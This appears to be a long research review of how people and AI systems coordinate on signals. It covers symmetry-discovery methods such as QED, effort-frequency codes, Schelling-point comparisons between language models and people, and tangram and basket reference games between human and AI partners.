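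The third method let training partners see the whole movement but gave the new observer only the energy, and it reached 61 per cent. The paper's introduction attributes this partly to the low-energy practice, but its results table lists 61 per cent without the practice and 56 per cent with it. Even 61 per cent is modest, since an observer that recognised only the three most common of the ten intents would score about 63 per cent.

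The agents had trouble putting the rarer intents in the right order. The two rarest came up about 3.8 and 3.4 per cent of the time, so swapping them saved very little energy. During a swap, the two intents also have to pass through the same energy level, where a receiver that relies on energy can't tell them apart. Success therefore falls before it rises, and a training algorithm that looks for small improvements tends to leave the order unchanged. With only two intents, observers who saw the energy were right at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common one. With five, they were right 60 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for always guessing the most common one.

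For human-AI pairs, the most relevant result is probably the 56 per cent for observers who saw whole movements after low-energy practice, because people can see an arm move but not how much energy it uses. Bullard and colleagues didn't test any human observers.

### Discovering which signals are interchangeable

An arm can make many movements that take the same energy, which creates ties even when every intent has a different frequency. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a simpler game with five intents and 17 signals. One signal had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group.

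A pair trained by self-play can save effort by using the lowest-effort signal for the most common intent and the four next-lowest-effort signals for the rest. But there are 24 ways to match those four signals with four intents, and a stranger can't tell which one the pair chose. Strangers who agreed only on the signal for the most common intent would be right with probability 0.44 + 0.56 × 1/4, or 58 per cent. A safer code gives each intent its own group of equal-effort signals and lets any signal in the group stand for it. This takes more effort but leaves strangers nothing to disagree about.

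Other-play finds the safer code if it is given information about which signals are interchangeable. Quasi-equivalence discovery (QED) infers this from the differences between good codes produced by separate training runs. It rests on the idea that swapping interchangeable signals in an optimal code gives another optimal code, and that separate runs are equally likely to produce either one.

The algorithm starts with an empty list of relabellings and trains several pairs. For each two pairs, *i* and *j*, it then looks for the relabelling φ that makes *j* behave most like *i*, by minimising the average of

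Σ πᵢ(*a* | *h*) × log[ πᵢ(*a* | *h*) / πⱼ(φ(*a*) | φ(*h*)) ]

Here πᵢ(*a* | *h*) is the probability that an agent in pair *i* takes action *a* after seeing *h*, and the sum runs over all actions. The result is zero if the relabelled pair behaves identically. If it is close enough to zero, the algorithm adds φ to the list. It then trains new pairs by other-play with the longer list, compares them, and repeats until agents do as well with strangers as with their own partners.

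Repetition matters because the first runs may reveal only some of the ties. Once the algorithm treats the four signals with the next-lowest cost as interchangeable, new pairs have a reason to spread the remaining intents over the next group up in cost, which exposes the next set of ties.

The researchers compared the methods on this task and on an easier one with ten signals, all of different cost.

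| Method | Strangers, ten different costs | Own partner, tied costs | Strangers, tied costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest intent | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Self-play | 42% | 95% | 24% |
| Self-play, keeping the best tenth of runs | 96% | 96% | 57% |
| Other-play, given the ties | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| QED | 96% | 93% | 93% |

On the easier task, ordinary self-play was enough once the researchers discarded the runs that got stuck on poor codes. This supports the basic proposal, since agents that trained separately and well reached the same code. With ties, the best self-play runs scored 57 per cent with strangers, almost exactly the figure calculated above. QED matched other-play without being told about the ties, and lost only two or three points with its own partner.

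QED needed both assumptions to do well with strangers. Its score with them fell from 93 per cent to between 20 and 27 per cent when all the signals were free or all the intents were equally common. The game was also very small, and Bullard and colleagues warn that QED can learn false equivalences if it compares codes that aren't optimal.

A later paper, *Expected Return Symmetries*, extended the search for symmetries to larger games. It looks for relabellings that leave the total score of good strategies unchanged, even if they change the game itself. For example, two actions might earn the same reward by different routes. In Hanabi, agents that learned 11 such relabellings averaged 21.6 points with partners they had not trained with. Agents using the same basic learning algorithm averaged 8.6 when given all 120 colour relabellings and 4.0 under plain self-play.

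Making an agent more compatible with strangers can make it much worse with familiar partners. In a harder version of Overcooked, the method raised the average score with strangers from 6.7 to 15.8 but lowered the score with familiar partners from 162 to 28. All the partners in these tests were artificial too.

### Do people save effort in the same way?

Human languages mostly follow the rule of using low-effort signals for common meanings. In the 1930s, the linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that more common words tend to be shorter, a pattern called the law of abbreviation. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths*, found that it also holds for how long words take to say in 46 languages from 14 families. The pattern alone doesn't prove that people are saving effort, because hitting keys at random, including the space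 bar, would also produce short "words" most often.

In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) tested why frequent words tend to be short, using 124 people and a tiny language. The language had names for two objects, one of which came up three times as often as the other. The long names, "zopekil" and "zopudon", could both be shortened to "zop", so two partners could use "zop" without ambiguity for only one of the objects. Each letter took 1.2 seconds to send. Messages took 4.8 seconds on average if "zop" meant the common object, 7.2 seconds if it meant the rare one, and 8.4 seconds if the partners always used the long names.

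Most pairs found the best code when they had incentives to be both quick and accurate. People rewarded only for speed mostly used "zop" for everything, and those asked only to be accurate used the long names. Even with both incentives, about a third of the players ended up with a reversed or otherwise wasteful code. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that these pairs succeeded early with "zop" for the rare object and then found it too hard to switch.

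Those players had a whole game to agree on a code with one partner. Bergen, Goodman and Levy (2012), in *That's what she (could have) said*, ran a closer test of whether strangers can use effort and frequency together. They told 140 people about three alien objects, which appeared 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and three meaningless messages, which cost the sender nothing, one cent and two cents. Players had a randomly chosen partner in each of five rounds. Senders tended to use cheaper messages for more common objects, and receivers tended to interpret them that way, mostly from the first round. This is good evidence that people share the idea of matching cheaper messages to more common objects, but these were only tendencies, which leaves plenty of room for misreadings.

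The simple rational speech act model can't explain this result, because the signals have no meanings to start from. As in the banana game, it helps to let the listener be unsure of the code, which is what Bergen and colleagues do. The speaker's rule, now including effort, is

S₁(*s* | *i*) ∝ [L₀(*i* | *s*) × e^(−cost of *s*)]^α

Suppose that three-quarters of the time the worker wants the robot to wait, and otherwise wants it to turn back. A lifted finger could mean either, while a lifted arm means only one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. The worker has little reason to lift an arm for "wait", which the robot would probably guess anyway, and more reason to lift one for "turn back". If α is 2 and the effort halves the arm signal's appeal, the probability that a lifted arm means "turn back" rises from 25 per cent to 46 per cent after one round of reasoning, 67 per cent after two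 and 89 per cent after three.

People make similar inferences in ordinary language. "I got the car to turn on" suggests more trouble than "I turned on the car". *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models had difficulty with this kind of inference, but models have improved a lot since then.

### Whose effort counts?

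The pressures that make people brief don't automatically apply to machines. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), the sender network wasn't penalized for length and longer messages were easier for the receiver network to tell apart, so the usual pattern of shorter messages for more common meanings disappeared. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that the pattern returned when researchers built in a human-like preference for less effort. According to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), language models also tend to be wordy, though *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they can develop shorter codes when told to.

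A designer can add a penalty for energy use, but the robot's ranking of movements may still differ from a person's. Turning a wrist through a full circle is easy for many robot arms and impossible for a human one. A person watching would have to rank the movements by how much energy the robot uses, which is hard to judge by sight.

The movement that takes the least energy may also not look like a signal. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people the path of a dot that represented someone walking. People were more likely to think the walker was communicating when nobody would take that path to get somewhere, especially if the path repeated itself. When the researchers added obstacles that explained the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7. A robot that saves energy by barely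 moving for its most common message could easily go unnoticed. To avoid this, the robot could start every message with the same conspicuous movement. This would add the same amount of energy to every message, so it wouldn't change which code uses the least.

Signals that resemble their meanings can also upset the expected order, in which more common meanings get simpler signals. Miton and Morin (2019), in *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation*, studied 25,115 uses of motifs on European coats of arms. Among motifs that depicted real things, such as lions, the more common ones tended to be more complex. Coats of arms are unusual because people draw them once and look at them many times. But someone who sees a robot swing its arm in a circle will probably think "turn round" before considering how much energy the swing took.

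Ranking intents by frequency isn't always right either, because some rare messages are urgent. If each unit of effort also delays the message, and delay matters three times as much for "turn back" as for the other two intents, the weight of "turn back" rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The worker should then use the finger for "turn back", the hand for "wait" and the arm for "pass". A robot that ranked intents by frequency alone would misread all three gestures. For example, it would read the finger as "wait" when the worker meant "turn back".

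## Do people and language models find the same choices obvious?

People and language models often disagree about which choice is obvious, though on everyday questions a person would match a model about as often as they would match another person. This matters when codes tie on effort and frequency, because strangers can then agree only if the same pairing stands out to both.

Suppose the road worker's three cards take equal effort and the three intents are equally common. The worker might rank the shapes by number of corners and use the circle for "wait", the triangle for "pass" and the square for "turn back". The robot might rank them alphabetically, which swaps the triangle and the square. Both orders are sensible, but the robot would misread two of the three cards.

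Most experiments on this question only test whether two parties pick the same item, with no signal and often no intent involved. They are still relevant because strangers who need a code are in effect picking from a list of possible codes.

### The coordination index

Researchers measure agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players picked the same option. If *n* players choose and *n*ⱼ of them pick option *j*, then

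CI = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The first player picked option *j* with probability *n*ⱼ/*n*, and *n*ⱼ − 1 of the other *n* − 1 players picked it too. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised score, which averages 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals the number of options if everyone agrees.

Suppose ten people and ten models choose among five options.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
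|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Models | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people match with probability (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/90, or 36 per cent, and two models with probability (9 × 8)/90, or 80 per cent. A person and a model match with probability (6 × 1 + 2 × 9)/100, or 24 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. So a high score among models is weak evidence of how well they would match with people.

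### Amsterdam and Nottingham

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that economists had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a 2010 paper. Each city had 14 questions. Players had to pick any option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders, and was told that its partner was another language model.

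People agreed little when they picked freely and much more when they tried to coordinate. Their normalised score rose from 1.12 to 1.85 in Amsterdam and from 1.20 to 2.18 in Nottingham. Models agreed more than people when picking freely, but their advantage shrank when coordinating. When coordinating, a mixed group of seven models did about as well as people in Amsterdam and clearly worse in Nottingham.

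Three of the Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps between people and models. One offered a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People chose money so consistently that two of them would match 87 per cent of the time, but models most often chose chocolate.

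The third question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, and models tended to choose whichever place came first. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score on the version where players guess a partner's choice then reached 4.75, compared with 2.77 for people, although a model that chose Ontario would still not match a person who chose Florida.

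The paper's theory section shows that players who rank options differently can still choose the same option if both see it as the only one of its kind. Other-play finds the odd lever this way. Ontario is also the only option of its kind, but the people in Nottingham weren't looking for the odd one out.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by what made them stand out, such as being extreme, unique or central. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B favoured central options, while people's choices were more varied. The sorting is only a rough guide, since an answer can stand out in several ways and it was done by another language model.

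Models from the same family agreed more than the mixed group did. These are the scores when Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models tried to coordinate within their own family, with the plain instructions and with a prompt about local culture.

| | People | Llama, plain | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, plain | Qwen, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
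| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

With plain instructions, the Llama models outscored people even in Nottingham, so the mixed group did poorly there partly because it combined models that tend to make different choices.

### Telling a model where its partner comes from

The cultural prompt told a model that it and its partner, a person, were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like as people from that city. With this prompt, the mixed group of models agreed with each other at least as much as people did. On the question about days and times, the models chose Saturday night almost every time.

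To see whether this brought the models closer to people, the researchers combined human answers with those from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and measured how the normalised score changed compared with human answers alone.

| Prompt, when the task was to coordinate | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the option most unlike the others | +0.01 | −1.04 |
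| Consider four ways an option can stand out | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Cultural | −0.09 | −0.49 |

If half the combined answers came from people, two answers drawn at random would form a mixed pair half the time, so

combined score = ¼ people's score + ¼ model's score + ½ mixed-pair score

In Nottingham, the combined score with plain instructions was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Even if the model's own score was only 1, the mixed-pair score could be at most about 1.0, the same as random guessing. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1.2 in Amsterdam, where the models had seemed to match people. The cultural prompt raises the limits to 1.8 in Nottingham and 2.1 in Amsterdam, but the true scores would be lower because the model's answers agree with each other more than chance predicts.

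The prompt closed the gap in agreement among models but not the gap between models and people. It also changed three things at once (the place, the human partner and the advice about preferences), so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It didn't help on the question with Florida. A robot may also not know where a stranger comes from.

Local knowledge can also mislead. One question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. With the cultural prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

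### Longer reasoning and larger models

GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much the model writes before it answers. In the two cities, higher settings didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. This is a poor way to find a partner because the order was random, so the partner may have seen a different option first.

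A bargaining game gave a similar result for reasoning but a different one for size. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares without conferring. If they agree on a disc, the player whose square they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With five discs, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and 32 of them leave no disc in dispute.

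An obvious solution is to give each disc to the nearer player. On one board, Blue then gets two discs worth 3 each and the other player gets three discs worth 3, 1 and 2, so both score 6 points. Aharon and colleagues matched the models' choices with those of university students from an earlier study, so this tests coordination with people. These are the average total scores over ten boards.

| The person's partner | Person's points | Partner's points | Total |
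|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 27.6 | 23.8 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 18.8 | 28.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 32.0 | 28.5 | 60.6 |
| A program that gives discs to the nearer player | 33.9 | 31.7 | 65.6 |
| A program that claims every disc | −11.1 | 37.5 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss-120B has about six times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-oss-20B. The larger model scored no higher than the smaller one, but its human partner scored 13 points more than the smaller model's partner, and the human-model pair outscored two people playing together. Averaged over both models, the pair's total was 53.1 points with low reasoning, 55.1 with medium and 53.6 with high.

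Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general effect of size. The game also suits a machine, because people and models can both identify the nearer square without sharing a culture. The simple program beat both models by using nearness as its rule.

### Finding lost hikers

In a third test, a model was given a map centred on where the search for a missing hiker began and had to predict where the hiker would be found. The researchers had records of 65 real cases. They compared a plain prompt with four that told the model to think about how people move and which features of the terrain stand out.

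Over all 65 cases, the best of the four prompts reduced the average prediction error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a notable feature, such as a trail junction or a lake, the average error fell from 2,580 metres to 2,410. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a stricter standard and counted 19 such cases, in which the average error fell from 3,086 metres to 2,882. In the remaining cases, the prompts usually made the predictions worse.

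A search team couldn't use this result to choose a prompt, because the models sorted the cases after seeing where each hiker was found. Lost hikers also may not be trying to go where searchers will look, so the test is more about predicting movement than about coordination.

### Copies of one model

An AI system can guess what a copy of itself will do by working out what it would do in the same position. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play single rounds with no communication.

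The comparison was with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In one example, two players earn 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They are in equilibrium if each chooses at random, with a 60% chance of picking their own favourite, and they then average 1.2 points each. Two copies of a model that both chose A earned 3 and 2 points.

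On the study's scale, 0 is the equilibrium result, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. Smaller open models often did well when they had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently, because identical reasoning led both copies of a model to the same option. A robot and a pedestrian at a narrow gap also have to choose differently, since one has to go while the other waits.

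In games with teams of two or three agents and three possible actions, nearly every model fell below the equilibrium in most games. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games to save money. Among the 11 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, size didn't predict success. None of these games included people.

### The same questions for people and models

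In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour and a flower. When the aim was to match, two people gave the same answer 31 per cent of the time, two copies of the same model 72 per cent, and two different models 53 per cent. *Can LLMs Coordinate? A Simple Schelling Point Experiment* informally tested five models from different companies, which did well on prompts such as "a capital in Europe" and worse on vaguer ones.

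People and models had the same most common answer on only four of Ballestero and colleagues' 12 topics. The study didn't report how often a person and a model would match, but multiplying the shares of the most common answers gives an estimate.

| Topic | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Two people match | Person and model match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose (84%) | rose (94%) | 71% | 79% |
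| Colour | blue (60%) | blue (82%) | 44% | 54% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 54% | 37% |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 30% | 26% |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 22% | 17% |
| Disease | cancer (51%) | influenza (33%) | 28% | 12% |

Across all 12 topics, a person and a model would match about 30 per cent of the time, almost as often as two people would. Models match people less often than other people do on topics where their favourite answers differ from people's, but more often where the favourites are the same, because models choose the shared favourite so consistently. A model that always gave people's most common answer would match a person 49 per cent of the time.

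A model could find it hard to match people's choice of month. The people took part on 24 November, which probably explains why so many of them chose November. A model would need to know the date and realise that everyone else would think of it too.

Telling the models that their partner was a person hardly changed how often copies of a model agreed, and reasoning models coordinated no better than others. But the researchers measured agreement between copies, so these results don't show whether the models' answers moved closer to people's.

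### When people know the partner is a machine

People may also choose differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had people play a coordination game in which either another person or ChatGPT made the partner's decision. People chose the most common option 69 per cent of the time when a person was deciding and 60 per cent when ChatGPT was. When they didn't know who was deciding, they behaved much as they did with a person. So a model that has learned how people choose with each other could still misjudge their choices when it is the partner.

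Live tests of matching between people and models are rare. In *Word Synchronization Challenge*, Cazalets (2025) describes a word game that can pair a person with a model, but proposes it mainly as a benchmark. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, 195 people each played ten rounds with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Both players wanted to match, but each preferred a different option. People often solve this game by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict that a simulated partner would alternate, yet kept choosing the option it preferred. When the researchers had it predict its partner's move before choosing, it matched people more often.

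Coordination is harder when players also have to time their moves. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a task in which a pedestrian and a vehicle must work out who goes first. The researchers put language models in one player's place at 6,924 moments and compared their moves with the other player's recorded path. With a plain description of the task, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models made collisions more likely than human players did, without getting through first any more often. Prompts that had helped models in games without movement didn't fix this. However, the recorded players couldn't react to the models, while a live pedestrian might have stepped back.

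## What happens when a person and an AI build signals together?

A person and an AI system tend to understand each other better with practice, but they usually stay well short of what two people achieve. By the end of one test with pictures, human pairs chose correctly 93 per cent of the time, pairs of AI models 99 per cent, and mixed pairs only about 70 per cent. The main exception is a model that researchers trained both to be brief and to be understood.

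When different choices seem obvious to each partner, practice gives them another chance to agree on a signal. However, most of the experiments are reference games and provide little evidence about intent.

### Fifty rounds with ten figures

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired students either with each other or with GPT-5, an OpenAI language model that can also process pictures. Both partners had the same ten tangrams, all of which looked vaguely like people. In each round, one partner typed a description of a marked figure and the other, who couldn't reply, picked a figure. Both then learned which figure was marked and which was picked, and they swapped roles for the next round. They played 50 rounds, with each figure coming up once in every block of ten. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was human.

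| Pair | Correct in the first block | Correct in the last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the mixed pairs did communicate. They improved by about four points per block, but at that rate they would need nearly 60 more rounds to match the human pairs, and improvement usually slows.

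The AI pairs started no better than the mixed pairs, but they improved from 56 to 86 per cent in the second block, which suggests that they learned from the feedback. If two copies of GPT-5 simply described and interpreted figures in the same way, they should have done well from the start.

People and models also described the figures differently. Human pairs mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles, squares and angles. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model sort the descriptions. It classed 68 per cent of those from human pairs as analogies and 12 per cent as geometric. For AI pairs, the shares were 5 and 38 per cent, and most of the other descriptions mixed the two. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. People also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people.

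To measure whether partners reused each other's words, the researchers compared each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. This score rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs but only to 0.3 in mixed pairs. AI pairs scored about twice as high as human pairs by the end, but the measure overstates their advantage because it penalizes shortening. A pair that shortens "leaping dancer, diamond head" to "leaping dancer" scores only 2/4, or 0.5, even though it kept the same name. A pair that repeats a 56-word description almost unchanged scores close to 1.

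### Does it help if the model writes like a person?

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They had refined the prompt in games between copies of the model until its descriptions resembled people's. They compared 39 human-AI pairs using this prompt with 39 human-AI pairs using the original prompt and 32 human pairs.

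The new prompt made messages in the mixed pairs about as short as those in human pairs, and a similar share were analogies. Accuracy rose slightly, by an amount barely distinguishable from chance variation, and stayed far below that of human pairs. The mixed pairs still reused fewer words than human pairs did.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt were brief and highly accurate, so short names alone were not the problem. They worked much less well between the model and a person.

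The new prompt did make the model harder to recognise as an AI. The share of people who thought their AI partner was human rose from 12 per cent with the original prompt to 59 per cent with the new one, which is no different from guessing. Among people with human partners, 84 per cent thought their partner was human. People who can't tell that their partner is a machine have less reason to check whether it has understood.

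### Reshaping a made-up vocabulary

Mixed pairs might do better with less to invent. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, taught both partners a starting vocabulary and let them change it through use. The words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", stood for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, with three options for each. Partners learned words for 15 of the 27 possible pictures. At first, no part of a word stood for a particular shape, colour or number.

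After two rounds of study, people could pick the right word about half the time but could write it correctly only 10 per cent of the time. The language model, Llama 3 70B, had the whole list in its prompt.

The partners then took turns naming a picture for the other to choose from four. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 52 per cent in the first of four rounds to 80 per cent in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

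These scores look closer to each other than those in the tangram game, but guessing is also easier with four pictures than with ten. If a receiver either understands a signal or picks at random, the scores of 66 and 80 per cent in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' game would mean that mixed pairs understood 55 per cent of signals and human pairs understood 73 per cent. The final scores in the tangram game would mean that they understood 67 and 92 per cent. By this rough measure, mixed pairs understood about three-quarters as many signals as human pairs in both experiments.

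People soon replaced most of the words they had learned, keeping only fragments. Some doubled a word to show number, writing "pufepufe" for two green shapes. AI pairs often gave several pictures the same word, so the receiver had to infer the meaning from the available choices. The vocabularies of mixed pairs were closer to those of human pairs than to those of AI pairs, with shorter words and fewer duplicates, so Llama seems to have adapted to people's habits more than they adapted to its.

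Llama had a handicap that the people didn't. When it had to name or identify a picture during the game, the program removed that picture's entry from Llama's list. Llama then had to infer the word from the words for similar pictures, even if the pair had just agreed on a word for it. This was a good test of whether the vocabulary had become systematic, but it prevented the model from remembering a name.

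### Baskets in the right order

In both games, each partner had to produce signals as well as interpret them. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the partners fixed roles and let them chat freely. The director had pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The matcher had to find each basket among 18 and put it in the right place. They played four rounds with the same baskets in different orders. The AI was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

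The 32 human pairs improved from 80 per cent accuracy to above 90. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket shaped like an animal, and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". Pairs of a person and an AI did not improve, whichever one directed. When the person directed, accuracy began lower than in any other condition and stayed roughly level, even though these pairs exchanged far more words than human pairs did. When GPT-5.2 directed, accuracy began at about 85 per cent and then fell by around 15 points a round.

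In one game, a person called a basket "the front facing rabbit with red eyes". GPT-5.2 found the right basket but asked whether it had little feet. The person mentioned the feet in the last two rounds and had stopped mentioning the eyes by the final round. The model then confirmed "the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet". The pair got the basket right but never settled on the shorter name.

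The steep fall with GPT-5.2 as director is weak evidence about conventions, partly because the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. If it described the seventh basket instead of the third, the matcher could understand the description perfectly and still lose the point. The model also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it questions at first and then gave up.

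GPT-5.2 also had only the text of earlier rounds, not the pictures, because a person would no longer have the pictures on screen either. But a person can still remember what "scary rodent" referred to.

Some of the same researchers restored the earlier pictures in a follow-up. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. All of them were highly accurate, whereas the accuracy of AI pairs in the original experiment fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The missing pictures are a plausible cause of that fall, but the researchers also corrected other parts of the program and didn't test the effect of the pictures separately.

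The follow-up compared a prompt to be "concise but informative" with a prompt to cut descriptions to one or two words. With the first, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round. With the second, it used three-quarters fewer. By the last round, its descriptions averaged fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", and it was right 97.5 per cent of the time. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the reasoning the model had to write down before each message. Still, the results fit those of Jones and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 barely shortened its messages until they told it to.

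The follow-up didn't include any people, so GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these experiments to have had human partners. The original researchers also paired different models with each other, running one or two games for each combination. GPT-5.2 and either Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 were right between 8 and 63 per cent of the time in the last round. These are too few games to rank the models, but they suggest that two capable models don't automatically understand each other.

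### Training a model to be brief and understood

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) got better results by changing the model itself. They used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, as the speaker in games with four pictures, each of which came up five times. In the training games, another model acted as the listener.

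For each target, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener responded to each. The training algorithm then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked to any that was longer or had failed. Suppose the four descriptions of a photograph are "man flying a red kite on the beach", "the red one", "red kite" and "kite", and only "kite" leads the listener to the wrong photograph. The speaker learns to prefer "red kite" to the other three. Because the speaker also has the record of earlier rounds, it can learn to shorten a description once the listener has seen a longer version.

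The researchers then tested the speaker with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and its success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, they became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. It tended to reuse its earlier words, dropping some and adding few new ones. People responded faster to it than to speakers that had not learned to be brief.

The speaker had to be trained for both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent during the game. One trained only for brevity did little better than chance when the researchers tested it with photographs and an AI listener.

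Agents that learn a code by self-play usually can't use it with new partners, but this training carried over to people. A likely reason is that the speaker started with English and learned with a fixed listener that had trained on captions written by people. The two models therefore couldn't develop a private code together, and the speaker had to find shorter English that the listener already understood.

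In the tangram games, Gemma couldn't at first produce distinct descriptions for different tangrams, so the researchers trained the part that processes pictures on descriptions people had written. The speaker had therefore already learned something about how people see tangrams before it was trained to be brief.

### Why the four results differ

| Study | Model | Who gives the signals | Choice | Mixed pairs |
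|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5 | Both, in turn | 1 of 10 tangrams | 54% rising to about 70% |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Both, in turn | 1 of 4 coloured shapes | 66% by the end |
| Zeng and colleagues (original experiment) | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Always the same partner | 12 of 18 baskets, in order | No improvement |
| Vaduguru and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, trained for the game | Always the AI | 1 of 4 photographs or tangrams | Steady improvement |

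Training probably explains most of Vaduguru and colleagues' success. Gemma 3 12B is much less capable overall than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and an ordinary version of it didn't shorten its messages in the photograph games.

Fixed roles probably helped too, because a person who only listens can adapt to the model's names without the model having to understand the person's. When partners take turns, a name lasts only if both can use it. But GPT-5.2 did worst when it gave all the descriptions.

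The tasks also differed in difficulty. Eighteen similar baskets are harder to name than four photographs, which usually have obvious names. A director in the basket game also had to keep track of the order, so some errors had nothing to do with naming. Partners could talk freely and correct misreadings, which should have offset some of this difficulty, but GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation so often that it became a burden.

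### Three explanations for the gap

Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models interpret the pictures differently. This fits the first block well, since a person who sees a dancer will have trouble with a description that lists triangles. It also fits a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues found that models and people tended to make different mistakes on tangrams, cited in the follow-up by Zeng and colleagues.

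Perception doesn't so easily explain why the gap lasts. After each round of Jones and colleagues' game, both partners know which figure was described. If they repeated their first descriptions word for word, they could do well from the second block on, whatever either of them saw in the figures. Two copies of GPT-5 did something close to this. People would struggle to do the same, because even five descriptions of 58 words come to nearly 300 words about triangles and angles. An analogy is easier to remember, but perhaps only for someone who can see the resemblance. A difference in perception could therefore keep the gap open by making the descriptions harder for people to remember.

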